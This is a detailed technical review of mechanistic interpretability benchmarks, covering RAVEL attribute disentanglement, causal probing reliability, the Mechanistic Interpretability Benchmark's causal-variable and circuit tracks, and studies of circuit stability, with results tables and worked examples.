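| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | The model's answers after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
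| MDBM | The same, with other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | The model's answers after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | The same, with other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA and the SAE learn their coordinates without labels, but a classifier trained on attribute labels then picks which coordinates to swap. PCA usually did best when it swapped as many coordinates as possible, which explains why it scores about the same as the full swap. The adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. On the Context split, ordinary linear probes predict almost every attribute perfectly, but swapping the adversarial probe's directions scores only 50.9%. Geiger and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT.

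MDAS scores highest on both splits. For cities held out of training, average Iso is 89.8%, up from 51.3% with ordinary DAS, although Cause falls from 73.0% to 57.1%. MDAS's higher overall score is partly to be expected, because its training objective is very close to RAVEL's score. The held-out entities and prompts guard against memorisation, but RAVEL has no equivalent of CausalGym's nonsense labels to show how much DAS could achieve through flexibility alone.

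The overall averages also hide some lopsided results. Huang and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best Disentangle score, so a method that can't find a good feature may do best by approaching one of the degenerate edits. For a city's language, the SAE has an Iso of 91.8% but a Cause of only 5.0%. For the size of objects, DBM gets 98.0% and 2.0%. Ordinary DAS goes to the other extreme on the past tense of verbs, with an Iso of 11.9% and a Cause of 92.0%. All three score about 50%, and none has isolated the attribute. (These figures are all for the Entity split.)

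The SAE's reconstruction error can also lower Iso by disturbing answers that should stay fixed, and lower Cause by losing information about the target. Huang and colleagues don't measure its effect, but their results suggest it mattered little, at least for physical objects. After texture edits, the answers about category, colour and size stay the same 95.3% of the time, and after size edits, the other three stay the same 95.0% of the time. These edits include the reconstruction error, so it can't have done much damage. But Cause is 29.0% for texture and 3.0% for size, which suggests that the choice of features is the main problem.

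This evidence comes from one language model and one SAE with 16,384 features, trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark later used RAVEL with Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and SAEBench adapted it to compare many SAEs.

### When the model may not keep the facts apart

A perfect score may be impossible because some attributes determine others. A city in Japan, for example, must also be in Asia. If the model stores only the country and works out the continent from it in a later layer, a correct edit from France to Japan would also change the continent, which would lower the method's RAVEL score. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model and argue that finding such pairs is informative in itself.

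Continent and time zone are harder to separate than country and continent. With ordinary DAS, editing almost any city attribute also tends to change the continent and the time zone, but MDAS removes most of this side effect. Part of the link between continent and time zone comes from the answer format, since time zones such as "Asia/Shanghai" begin with the continent.

Country and language are harder to separate, as are latitude and longitude. Even MDAS can't separate these pairs, and the adversarial probe, DBM, MDBM and DAS also do poorly on them despite their different training objectives. This makes it more likely that the difficulty lies in the model. However, all five methods swap neurons or linear subspaces at one token in one layer. If the model encodes country and language separately but nonlinearly, or spreads them across several tokens, all five could fail for the same reason.

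MDAS may succeed in changing an entity's country without changing its continent even if the model normally computes the two together. MDAS is trained to keep the continent fixed, so it may learn a direction that cancels the effect that changing the country would otherwise have on the continent.

Verbs are probably the clearest case where it is questionable to require an edit to change one attribute and leave the others alone. For example, RAVEL requires an edit that changes a verb's past tense from "sealed" to "escaped" but leaves its third-person form as "seals". For unseen verbs, MDAS achieves a Cause score of just 1.2% on the past tense. The natural explanation is that the model represents which verb it is reading and derives both forms from that, so there may be no separate past-tense fact to edit.

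How well attributes can be separated also depends on the layer. For the country feature, MDAS in the early layers generalises poorly to new cities. The Cause score is fairly high from layer 8, but the Iso score is only about 0.5 at that layer and doesn't reach 0.8 until layer 16, halfway through the model. A low score at one layer may therefore mean only that the attributes have not yet separated.

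### Completeness against selectivity in causal probing

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) studies the same tension in interventions that use probes. These methods train a probe for a property, then use the probe to remove that property from an activation or change its value. Unlike the interchange interventions in RAVEL, they don't need a source input.

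The task is subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. In "the boy with the keys [verb] the door", the intervention should change the grammatical number of "boy" and leave that of "keys" alone. Because nobody can directly observe what the model encodes, Canby and colleagues train separate "validation" probes to check the edited activations. They use 40% of the data for these probes, another 40% for the probes that drive the interventions, and the rest for testing. They also balance the validation probes' training data so that the two nouns' numbers are independent. Otherwise, a probe for the number of "boy" might learn to rely partly on the number of "keys".

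Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended one. If the edit should make "boy" plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For a removal, the ideal is an even split between singular and plural. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for "keys" moves, relative to the furthest it could move. If the probability of plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. (CausalGym uses "selectivity" for something else, the real score minus the control score.)

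Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/(0.9 + 0.75) = 0.82. The harmonic mean is zero whenever either part is zero, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero. Using the harmonic mean in RAVEL would lower the SAE's score for a city's language from 48.4% to 9.5%.

The results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, are as follows.

| Method | Type of intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
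|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Every method has a setting that controls its strength, such as how far it may move the activation or how many dimensions it may delete. Stronger interventions generally raise completeness and lower selectivity. In RAVEL, a larger subspace can likewise raise Cause and lower Iso.

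INLP and AlterRep use the same linear classifiers but score differently because INLP deletes the property, while AlterRep pushes the activation to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries. Canby and colleagues argue that deletion scores badly because every subject noun in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes have never seen an activation without one. The low completeness may therefore be partly a failure of the test. Better removal methods may still reduce collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that both methods remove information in a more targeted way than INLP.

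The nonlinear methods train a small neural network as the probe and use its gradients to change the activation. FGSM, the simplest, moves every number in the activation up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the probe favour the new value. In BERT, the nonlinear methods are the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep is the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12, so testing only the last layer understates how well the nonlinear methods work. Across BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models, nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. This could be because earlier layers encode the property nonlinearly, whereas the last layer has to encode it in a form that the model's linear output step can use.

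The nonlinear methods may merely be good at fooling probes. They work like adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture flips the label, and attacks designed for one classifier often work on another. But the ranking of methods stayed much the same with linear validation probes, which is somewhat reassuring.

The model's own behaviour is a better check. BERT normally prefers the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. At most settings, AlterRep makes it pick the wrong form almost every time, whereas general damage would tend to leave it guessing, with accuracy around 50%. The nonlinear methods can reduce accuracy as much in BERT's last layer, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturb the other noun more.

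These experiments involve only two properties with two values each, and "boy" and "keys" are separate words whose grammatical number varies independently. Country and language are much more closely related. Applying a nonlinear intervention to the RAVEL pairs that are hardest to separate would help show whether the model ties those facts together or whether linear methods are too limited to separate them.

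## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: locating the steps of a hypothesised algorithm

CausalGym and RAVEL test whether a method can find a property of a word or an entity, such as a noun's number or a city's continent. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) adds intermediate quantities that a model might compute, such as the carried 1 in an addition. It has two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits. The other, the causal-variable track, scores methods for finding where a model represents a variable from a hypothesised algorithm.

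### Tasks, models and fixed source inputs

The causal-variable track uses five tasks.

| Task | Example | Variables to find | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered colours | Position of the right answer, its letter | 110 |
| ARC (Easy), school science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four lettered answers | The same | 2,251 |
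| Two-digit addition | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | The carry | 34,400 |
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Position and identity of the repeated name | 10,000 |
| RAVEL, cities only | "Paris is in the continent of" | Country, continent, language | 100,000 |

The circuit track uses the first four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose addition and indirect object identification because many researchers had already studied them, and the two multiple-choice tasks because few or no researchers had. Methods that researchers keep refining on the same few tasks may work only on those tasks.

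The benchmark's four language models are Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) and GPT-2 Small (117 million). None of them does well on every task. GPT-2 picks the right name in 92% of the indirect-object sentences but answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Gemma-2 answers all of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 65% of the additions. The causal-variable track drops every example on which the model gets the base or the source input wrong, so its scores apply only to how a model reaches right answers.

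MIB fixes the source inputs for every base input, so nobody can improve a score by choosing easier pairs. Researchers develop a method on public training, validation and test sets, then submit it to an online leaderboard that evaluates it on a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that never appear in the public sets.

### Forcing a carry

The hypothesised algorithm for addition is the one children learn. It adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if they total 10 or more, and adds the carry to the two tens digits. For the base input 17 + 25, the ones digits total 12, so the answer ends in 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.

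For the source input 30 + 47, the ones digits total 7, so the carry is 0. Putting that carry into the base computation changes the tens digit to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and leaves the ones digit at 2, so the algorithm now gives 32. If a method has found the model's carry, swapping the features it selected should also make the model answer 32. An answer of 42 means the swap had no effect, 77 means it transferred the source's whole answer, and 37 would suggest that it transferred the ones digit along with the carry.

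Half of the source inputs are random additions like this one. In about half of those pairs, the base and source have the same carry, so swapping it should change nothing. Mueller and colleagues designed the other half of the source inputs so that the carry always differs and everything else stays as similar as possible. For example, they pair 27 + 64 = 91 with 21 + 60 = 81. The numbers being added have the same tens digits, both answers end in 1, and swapping the carry should turn 91 into 81.

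But 81 is also the source's answer, so a swap that copies the whole answer, or only its tens digit, passes this test without intervening on the carry. If all the designed pairs work like this one, copying the answer scores about 50% overall, because it passes the designed half and fails nearly all of the random half. An intervention that does nothing scores about 25%, because it passes the half of the random pairs that require no change.

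### Separating the position of an answer from its letter

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the right answer's position in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. Position and letter are easy to confuse because the fourth answer in an ordinary question is always D.

Mueller and colleagues separate them by changing the order of the answers, the letters, or both. In the base question, salmon meat is pink and the options are A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink, so the right answer is D. The table shows what the model should answer after each swap.

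| Options in the source question | Source's answer | If the swap transfers the position | If the swap transfers the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C | C | C |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L | D | L |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F | C | F |

The first source can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict C, but the third source can. If the swapped features hold the position, the model should answer C, the letter of the third option in the *base* question. If they hold the letter, it should answer F, even though F isn't an option in the base question.

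The benchmark averages scores over all three kinds of source. A swap that always transfers the source's answer therefore scores 100% for the letter but only 33% for the position. An intervention that does nothing scores 0% for the letter and also 33% for the position, because it passes on the second kind of source.

### What a submission contains and how the baselines work

A submission to this track consists of a trained featurizer, its inverse, the features that supposedly hold the variable, and code that picks the token at which to intervene. The code is needed because the position of the right token can vary. For example, the letter of the correct option comes at a different point in each question. The benchmark then runs the interchange interventions and calculates interchange intervention accuracy.

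Mueller and colleagues tested five baselines, at every layer and at one or two hand-picked tokens for most tasks:

- The simplest swaps the whole activation.
- Three others learn a mask, using the differential binary masking (DBM) that RAVEL also used. The mask selects among single neurons, principal components from PCA, or SAE features.
- DAS learns its own directions, 16 of them for the carry and for the answer's position.

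Every mask is trained to make the swap give the output that the causal model predicts. This makes the comparison between neurons, principal components and SAE features cleaner than in RAVEL, where Huang and colleagues used masks for neurons but a classifier to choose SAE features.

MIB also corrects for the SAE's reconstruction error by adding the base activation's error back after the intervention. Suppose the base activation is (1, 3) and the SAE reconstructs it as (0.9, 2.8), an error of (0.1, 0.2). If swapping a feature changes the reconstruction to (3.9, 2.8), adding the error back gives (4, 3). An SAE intervention that swaps no features therefore leaves the activation unchanged. However, any part of the variable that the SAE failed to capture stays at its base value.

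### Which variables the methods found

Each cell below gives the average accuracy over all layers, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer letter, Gemma-2 | Continent, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (83) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 68 (80) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
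| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 62 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 53 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

The result for the answer's position is the track's best evidence that a model follows a hypothesised algorithm. DAS scores 93% in Gemma-2's best layer, far above the 33% that a swap could score by merely copying the answer. It finds the position in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token of the prompt, as expected if the model computes the position before looking up the letter. Results on the science questions are similar, with scores of 88% in Gemma-2's best layer and 84% in Llama-3.1's. However, the scores support only the position variable and don't show how the model decides which option is right, a step that the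 causal model treats as a lookup table.

Best-layer scores barely distinguish the methods. Swapping the whole activation gets 100% for the answer's letter, but this is guaranteed in the last layer at the last token, as with CausalGym's full swap. For the answer's position in Qwen-2.5, a whole swap reaches 99% in its best layer and DAS reaches 100%. Averages across layers separate them better, at 49% and 78%, though even a perfect method might not average 100%, since a model may not have worked out the position in its early layers. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

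SAE features had lower average accuracy than single neurons in all 16 combinations of task, model and variable for which Mueller and colleagues report both. In Gemma-2's best layer for the answer's position, the SAE mask scored 65%, compared with 77% for swapping everything, even though the mask could select every feature. This may be because the intervention always keeps the base's reconstruction error, which may contain some of the information about position. Other researchers had trained these public SAEs on general text, so the comparison shows how useful such SAEs are for finding a variable chosen in advance. They could still be useful for discovering variables that nobody has thought of.

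For RAVEL, MIB replaces the separate Cause and Iso scores with a single accuracy. Half of the prompts are about the attribute that should change and half are about one that shouldn't, so trivial edits score around 50%. In Llama-3.1, DAS does reasonably well on continent (75%), less well on language (63%) and poorly on country (58%). Huang and colleagues also found country and language hard to separate.

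Indirect object identification needs a different score because its causal model predicts a number. Wang and colleagues had found in 2023 that four attention heads in GPT-2 Small make the repeated name ("John" in the example) less likely as the next word. The heads use two signals, one for the name's position in the sentence and one for its identity. Mueller and colleagues fitted this formula for the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right name and the repeated one:

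log-ratio = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × identity signal

Each signal is 1 normally and −1 when the swap reverses it. Without a swap, the formula gives 2.82. Reversing only the position signal should lower this to −1.19, so that the model prefers the wrong name. Reversing only the identity signal should lower it only to 1.29.

The score is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the model's actual output, so lower is better. DAS gets 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the best way of assigning whole heads to the two signals. An error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by about 1.4, which is almost as large as the effect of reversing the identity (1.54). Some of this error is unavoidable, because the formula predicts the same value for every sentence with the same signals. Even so, the size of the error makes the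 evidence for a separate identity signal weaker than the ranking of methods suggests.

### Is there a carry to find?

No method convincingly locates the carry. In Gemma-2, average scores range from 29% to 33%, not far above the 25% for doing nothing, and DAS does no better than the masks. DAS does better in Llama-3.1, averaging 54% and reaching 65% at its best layer, but this seems to come largely from the designed pairs, where the carry appears to emerge in the middle layers at the last token. Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" on the random pairs.

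They think DAS found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes along with the carry in the designed pairs. In the designed pair 27 + 64 and 21 + 60, transferring the tens digit turns 91 into 81, as the algorithm predicts. In the random pair 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, it turns 42 into 72, but the algorithm predicts 32. The scores in the table average over both kinds of pair, so they make the result for Llama look better than it is.

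Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, which would mean the hypothesis is wrong, or they may represent it nonlinearly, in which case a method that swaps directions or neurons would miss it.

The first has some independent support. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". For example, one part of a model might estimate that 17 + 25 lies between 38 and 47, while another works out that the answer ends in 2. Only 42 fits both. Neither part has computed a carry, so there would be no carry for DAS to find, however good it was.

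The success of DAS on the answer's position also counts slightly against the hypothesised algorithm, because it shows that the method can find an intermediate variable in these same models. But the baselines' search for the carry covered only the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, one layer at a time. Gemma-2 also splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama-3.1 represents a two-digit number as one token, so the two models may add in different ways or at different places. The low scores are good evidence against a carry that lies along a few directions at one of those two tokens, but much weaker evidence that these models never compute one.

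A more informative test would compare rival algorithms on the same pairs. Accuracy counts every answer other than 32 as the same failure, but a swap that produces 72 suggests that the swapped feature encodes the tens digit, and one that leaves the answer at 42 suggests that the model doesn't use the feature. Researchers could work out which answer a set of heuristics predicts for each swap, then check whether those predictions match the model's answers better than the carry algorithm's do.

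### Nonlinear featurizers in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal-variable track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, a function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network, also ending in tanh, that mixes the features during training.

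These are the results for Llama-3.1, again with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |

The improvement on country is the most interesting, because linear methods had done badly on it in both RAVEL and MIB. It fits with the model separating a city's country from its other attributes in a way that single directions can't capture. Results for the carry did not improve. This is only weak evidence against the model representing the carry nonlinearly, because tanh is one kind of nonlinearity and the team did not submit its more flexible method for this variable.

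A more flexible featurizer may also score higher without revealing more about the model. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear featurizer could find any feature, including one the model doesn't have, because the featurizer may learn to compute the variable itself. They cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), in which differences between layers that appeared with linear featurizers disappeared with nonlinear ones.

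The small network did about as well as tanh alone on RAVEL. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect the more flexible featurizer to score higher if flexibility explained the gains. But this track, like RAVEL, has no control task, so nobody can tell from the leaderboard how much of the rise from 75% to 84% reflects how Llama-3.1 represents continents. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone treats the learned features as variables the model uses.

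## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: finding and scoring circuits

Some parts of a language model must do its addition, even if they don't carry digits as people do. MIB's circuit track scores methods for finding such parts. A method has to identify a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour without the rest, but it doesn't have to work out what any part represents.

### What a circuit is and how MIB tests one

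The main components of a transformer are its attention heads and its MLP blocks (small networks that process each token position separately). Each component adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that later components take as input. Researchers can therefore treat the network as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. The full graph is large even for small models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,324 edges in Pythia-70M and 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B.

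MIB tests whether a circuit is sufficient by running the model on the base input while giving every edge outside the circuit the value it has on the source input. Suppose that on the base input, an attention head receives 2 through an edge in the circuit and 3 through an edge outside it, and that the outside edge carries −1 on the source input. During the test, the head receives 2 + (−1) = 1 instead of 2 + 3 = 5. The circuit passes if the model still behaves as it normally does on the base input.

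The choice of source partly defines the task. For a sentence in which John gives Mary an apple, a source in which Mary is the giver tests how the model chooses between the two names. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the source replaces a name with a random one, it instead tests whether the model chooses the right name over a random name. In either case, edges that only lead the model to expect some name have about the same value on both inputs, so a circuit can omit them with little effect on its output.

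The score for a single circuit is its faithfulness:

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

Here m is the logit difference, the logarithm of how many times more probable the base's answer is than the source's. In the empty circuit, every edge carries its source value. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. If the empty circuit instead favours the source's answer as strongly as the full model favours the base's, its m is −4, and the same circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.875. Faithfulness is not a percentage of right answers, since it depends on the size of the logit differences, including the empty circuit's.

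### Two scores for two purposes

Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. Suppose three components contribute 3, 2 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of 4, and an empty circuit has a logit difference of 0. A circuit with only the first two components has a logit difference of 5, so its faithfulness is 5/4, or 1.25. A score above 1 is an improvement if the aim is to find the components that help the model do the task, but an error if the aim is to explain everything the model does on the task.

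Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work often mixed up these aims, so they use two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. At a given size, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.25 adds more to CPR than an exact copy of the model would, but it adds as much to CMD as a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.75.

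Real circuits can be much further from a faithfulness of 1 than this. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a Pythia-70M circuit that handles one kind of garden-path sentence. Two circuits for garden paths in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Lowering the threshold for including a feature moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and unevenly, so a score at one threshold is weak evidence about the method that found the circuit.

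MIB therefore requires circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimates the area by joining the points with straight lines. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron counts as a small fraction of them.

A useless method should get a CMD of roughly 0.75 and a CPR of roughly 0.25. Suppose it recovers nothing with up to 50% of the edges and, like any method, everything with 100%. The first half of the range adds 0.5 to its CMD, and the straight line from 0 to 1 over the second half adds 0.25. Its CPR is the area under that line, which is also 0.25. Random circuits in MIB get a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

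The areas also give very little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up only 5% of the range. A method that recovers nothing at 2% and everything from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, which looks almost perfect.

### How the methods choose edges

Most methods give each edge an importance score, then build a circuit from the edges with the highest scores.

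| Method | How it scores an edge | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Gives the edge its source value and measures the change in logit difference | At least one run per edge for every example |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient | A few passes for all edges together |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Averages the gradient over five steps between the base and source input embeddings | About five times as much as EAP |
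| EAP-IG-activations | Averages over five steps between the base and source activations, layer by layer | Five times the number of layers |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Trains a mask over all edges | A training run, with too much memory for the larger models |
| Information flow routes | Compares the sender's output with the receiver's input | No source run or gradient |

Exact patching soon becomes impractical. With 80,581 edges and 1,000 examples, it needs about 81 million runs.

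EAP avoids this with a straight-line estimate. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every edge, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes with that edge's value. The estimate fails when the relationship is not a straight line. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with an edge's value up to 2 and is flat beyond that. If the value is 3 on the base and 0 on the source, replacing it changes the logit difference by −2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP would estimate no effect.

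The versions with integrated gradients (IG) correct for this by measuring the gradient at several points between the start and end values. At 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1.8, close to the true −2.

Uniform gradient sampling works like the masks in the causal-variable track, but it selects edges, and the goal is to keep the model's output close to the original. Information flow routes involve no intervention. An edge gets a high score if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, on the assumption that the sender contributed much of that input.

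### Results against random circuits

Each cell below gives the CMD from Mueller and colleagues' original MIB paper. Lower is better, and a dash means that they did not run the method. ARC Challenge has harder science questions than ARC Easy. Llama-3.1 gets 79% right on ARC Challenge and 93% on ARC Easy.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
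|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

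EAP-IG-inputs does best on average across the benchmark. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2, it scores 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). On ARC Challenge it scores 0.22, which could mean that its circuits are off by 22% on average, or that they recover none of the model's behaviour until they contain more than a tenth of the edges. Plain EAP does slightly better on ARC Challenge, even though its estimates are cruder.

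On ARC, the source input only reorders or relabels the answers, so the model's processing of facts, such as tigers having stripes, should be much the same in both runs. Even a circuit with a perfect score would therefore mostly show how the model maps the right answer to its letter, rather than how it finds that answer.

The poor results for exact patching are more surprising, since it measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate. It has the best score on indirect objects in GPT-2 but scores 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. A more basic problem is that it changes one edge at a time, whereas the test replaces thousands at once. When either of two edges is enough on its own, patching gives both a score of zero, and a circuit that omits both fails. This can't fully explain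 why the gradient methods do better, because they also score edges one by one. Considering many edges together doesn't guarantee success either, since uniform gradient sampling does that and isn't the best method overall.

Circuits made of whole components score poorly (the best version gets 0.24 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2) because including a component means including all its outgoing edges, even those the circuit doesn't need. Information flow routes usually beat random circuits, but not on ARC Challenge. The method can fail because an edge can carry a lot of information that doesn't affect the choice between two answers.

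### What the shared task added

Three teams entered the circuit track of the 2025 shared task. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best version averages the edge scores of EAP, both IG variants and a trained mask that starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected after scoring. They noticed that an edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose score kept changing sign. They also reserved a share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and replaced greedy selection with an exact optimisation. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

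The following results from Arad and colleagues are all on the private test set and so are separate from those in the table above.

| Method | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, indirect objects, GPT-2 | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.19 |
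| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | – | 2.24 | 0.45 |

Most of the gains in CMD are about 0.01, and there was little room for more on these tasks. But improved edge selection did worse than plain EAP on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. No team submitted circuits for ARC Challenge, where an improvement would have been most informative.

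Combining scores raised CPR much more clearly, from 1.85 to 2.43 on indirect objects. But an average faithfulness of 2.43 means that the circuits are, on average, at least 1.43 away from matching the model, so they can't be the circuits that gave the CMD of 0.03. Presumably the CPR circuits contain the edges that help most, while the CMD circuits contain the edges with the largest effects in either direction. One method therefore produced two different sets of circuits for indirect objects, and Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

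### Small changes to the test

MIB fixes the source inputs and the replacement rule because earlier scores depended heavily on them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined three published circuits, including GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects. They varied details such as how to replace the activations outside the circuit, and found that seemingly minor choices often changed faithfulness significantly. Circuit scores from different papers were therefore not comparable.

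A common test makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that the test was designed the right way. In MIB, circuits found using source activations score better than circuits found using average activations, which is unsurprising because the test also uses source activations.

### Does a method find the same circuit twice?

A fixed test also doesn't measure whether a method would find the same circuit from slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first appeared October 2025), using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and choosing a year later than the one in the prompt.

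Exact patching in GPT-2 involves no approximation, yet the effect of a single edge still varied across inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. An edge's importance therefore depends partly on the input, and EAP adds further noise.

Next, they drew 100 resampled versions of each dataset and ran the whole procedure on each. They measured agreement between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. The average was 0.56, or about 72 shared edges for two circuits of 100 edges each. On average, the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs.

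Circuits agreed better when the datasets were newly generated (0.79) or the prompts were paraphrased (0.80) than when one dataset was resampled. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But it is odd that resampling a dataset changed the circuits more than replacing it did. The paraphrasing result also isn't directly comparable, because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

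The choice of settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two configurations of EAP-IG-inputs gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the year task. These circuits shared only 3 of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their error rates were almost identical, at 20% and 19%. For the indirect-object task, one pair of circuits shared 1 edge out of 14. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 69% of inputs, so the instability may mean only that the procedure had not found a working circuit.

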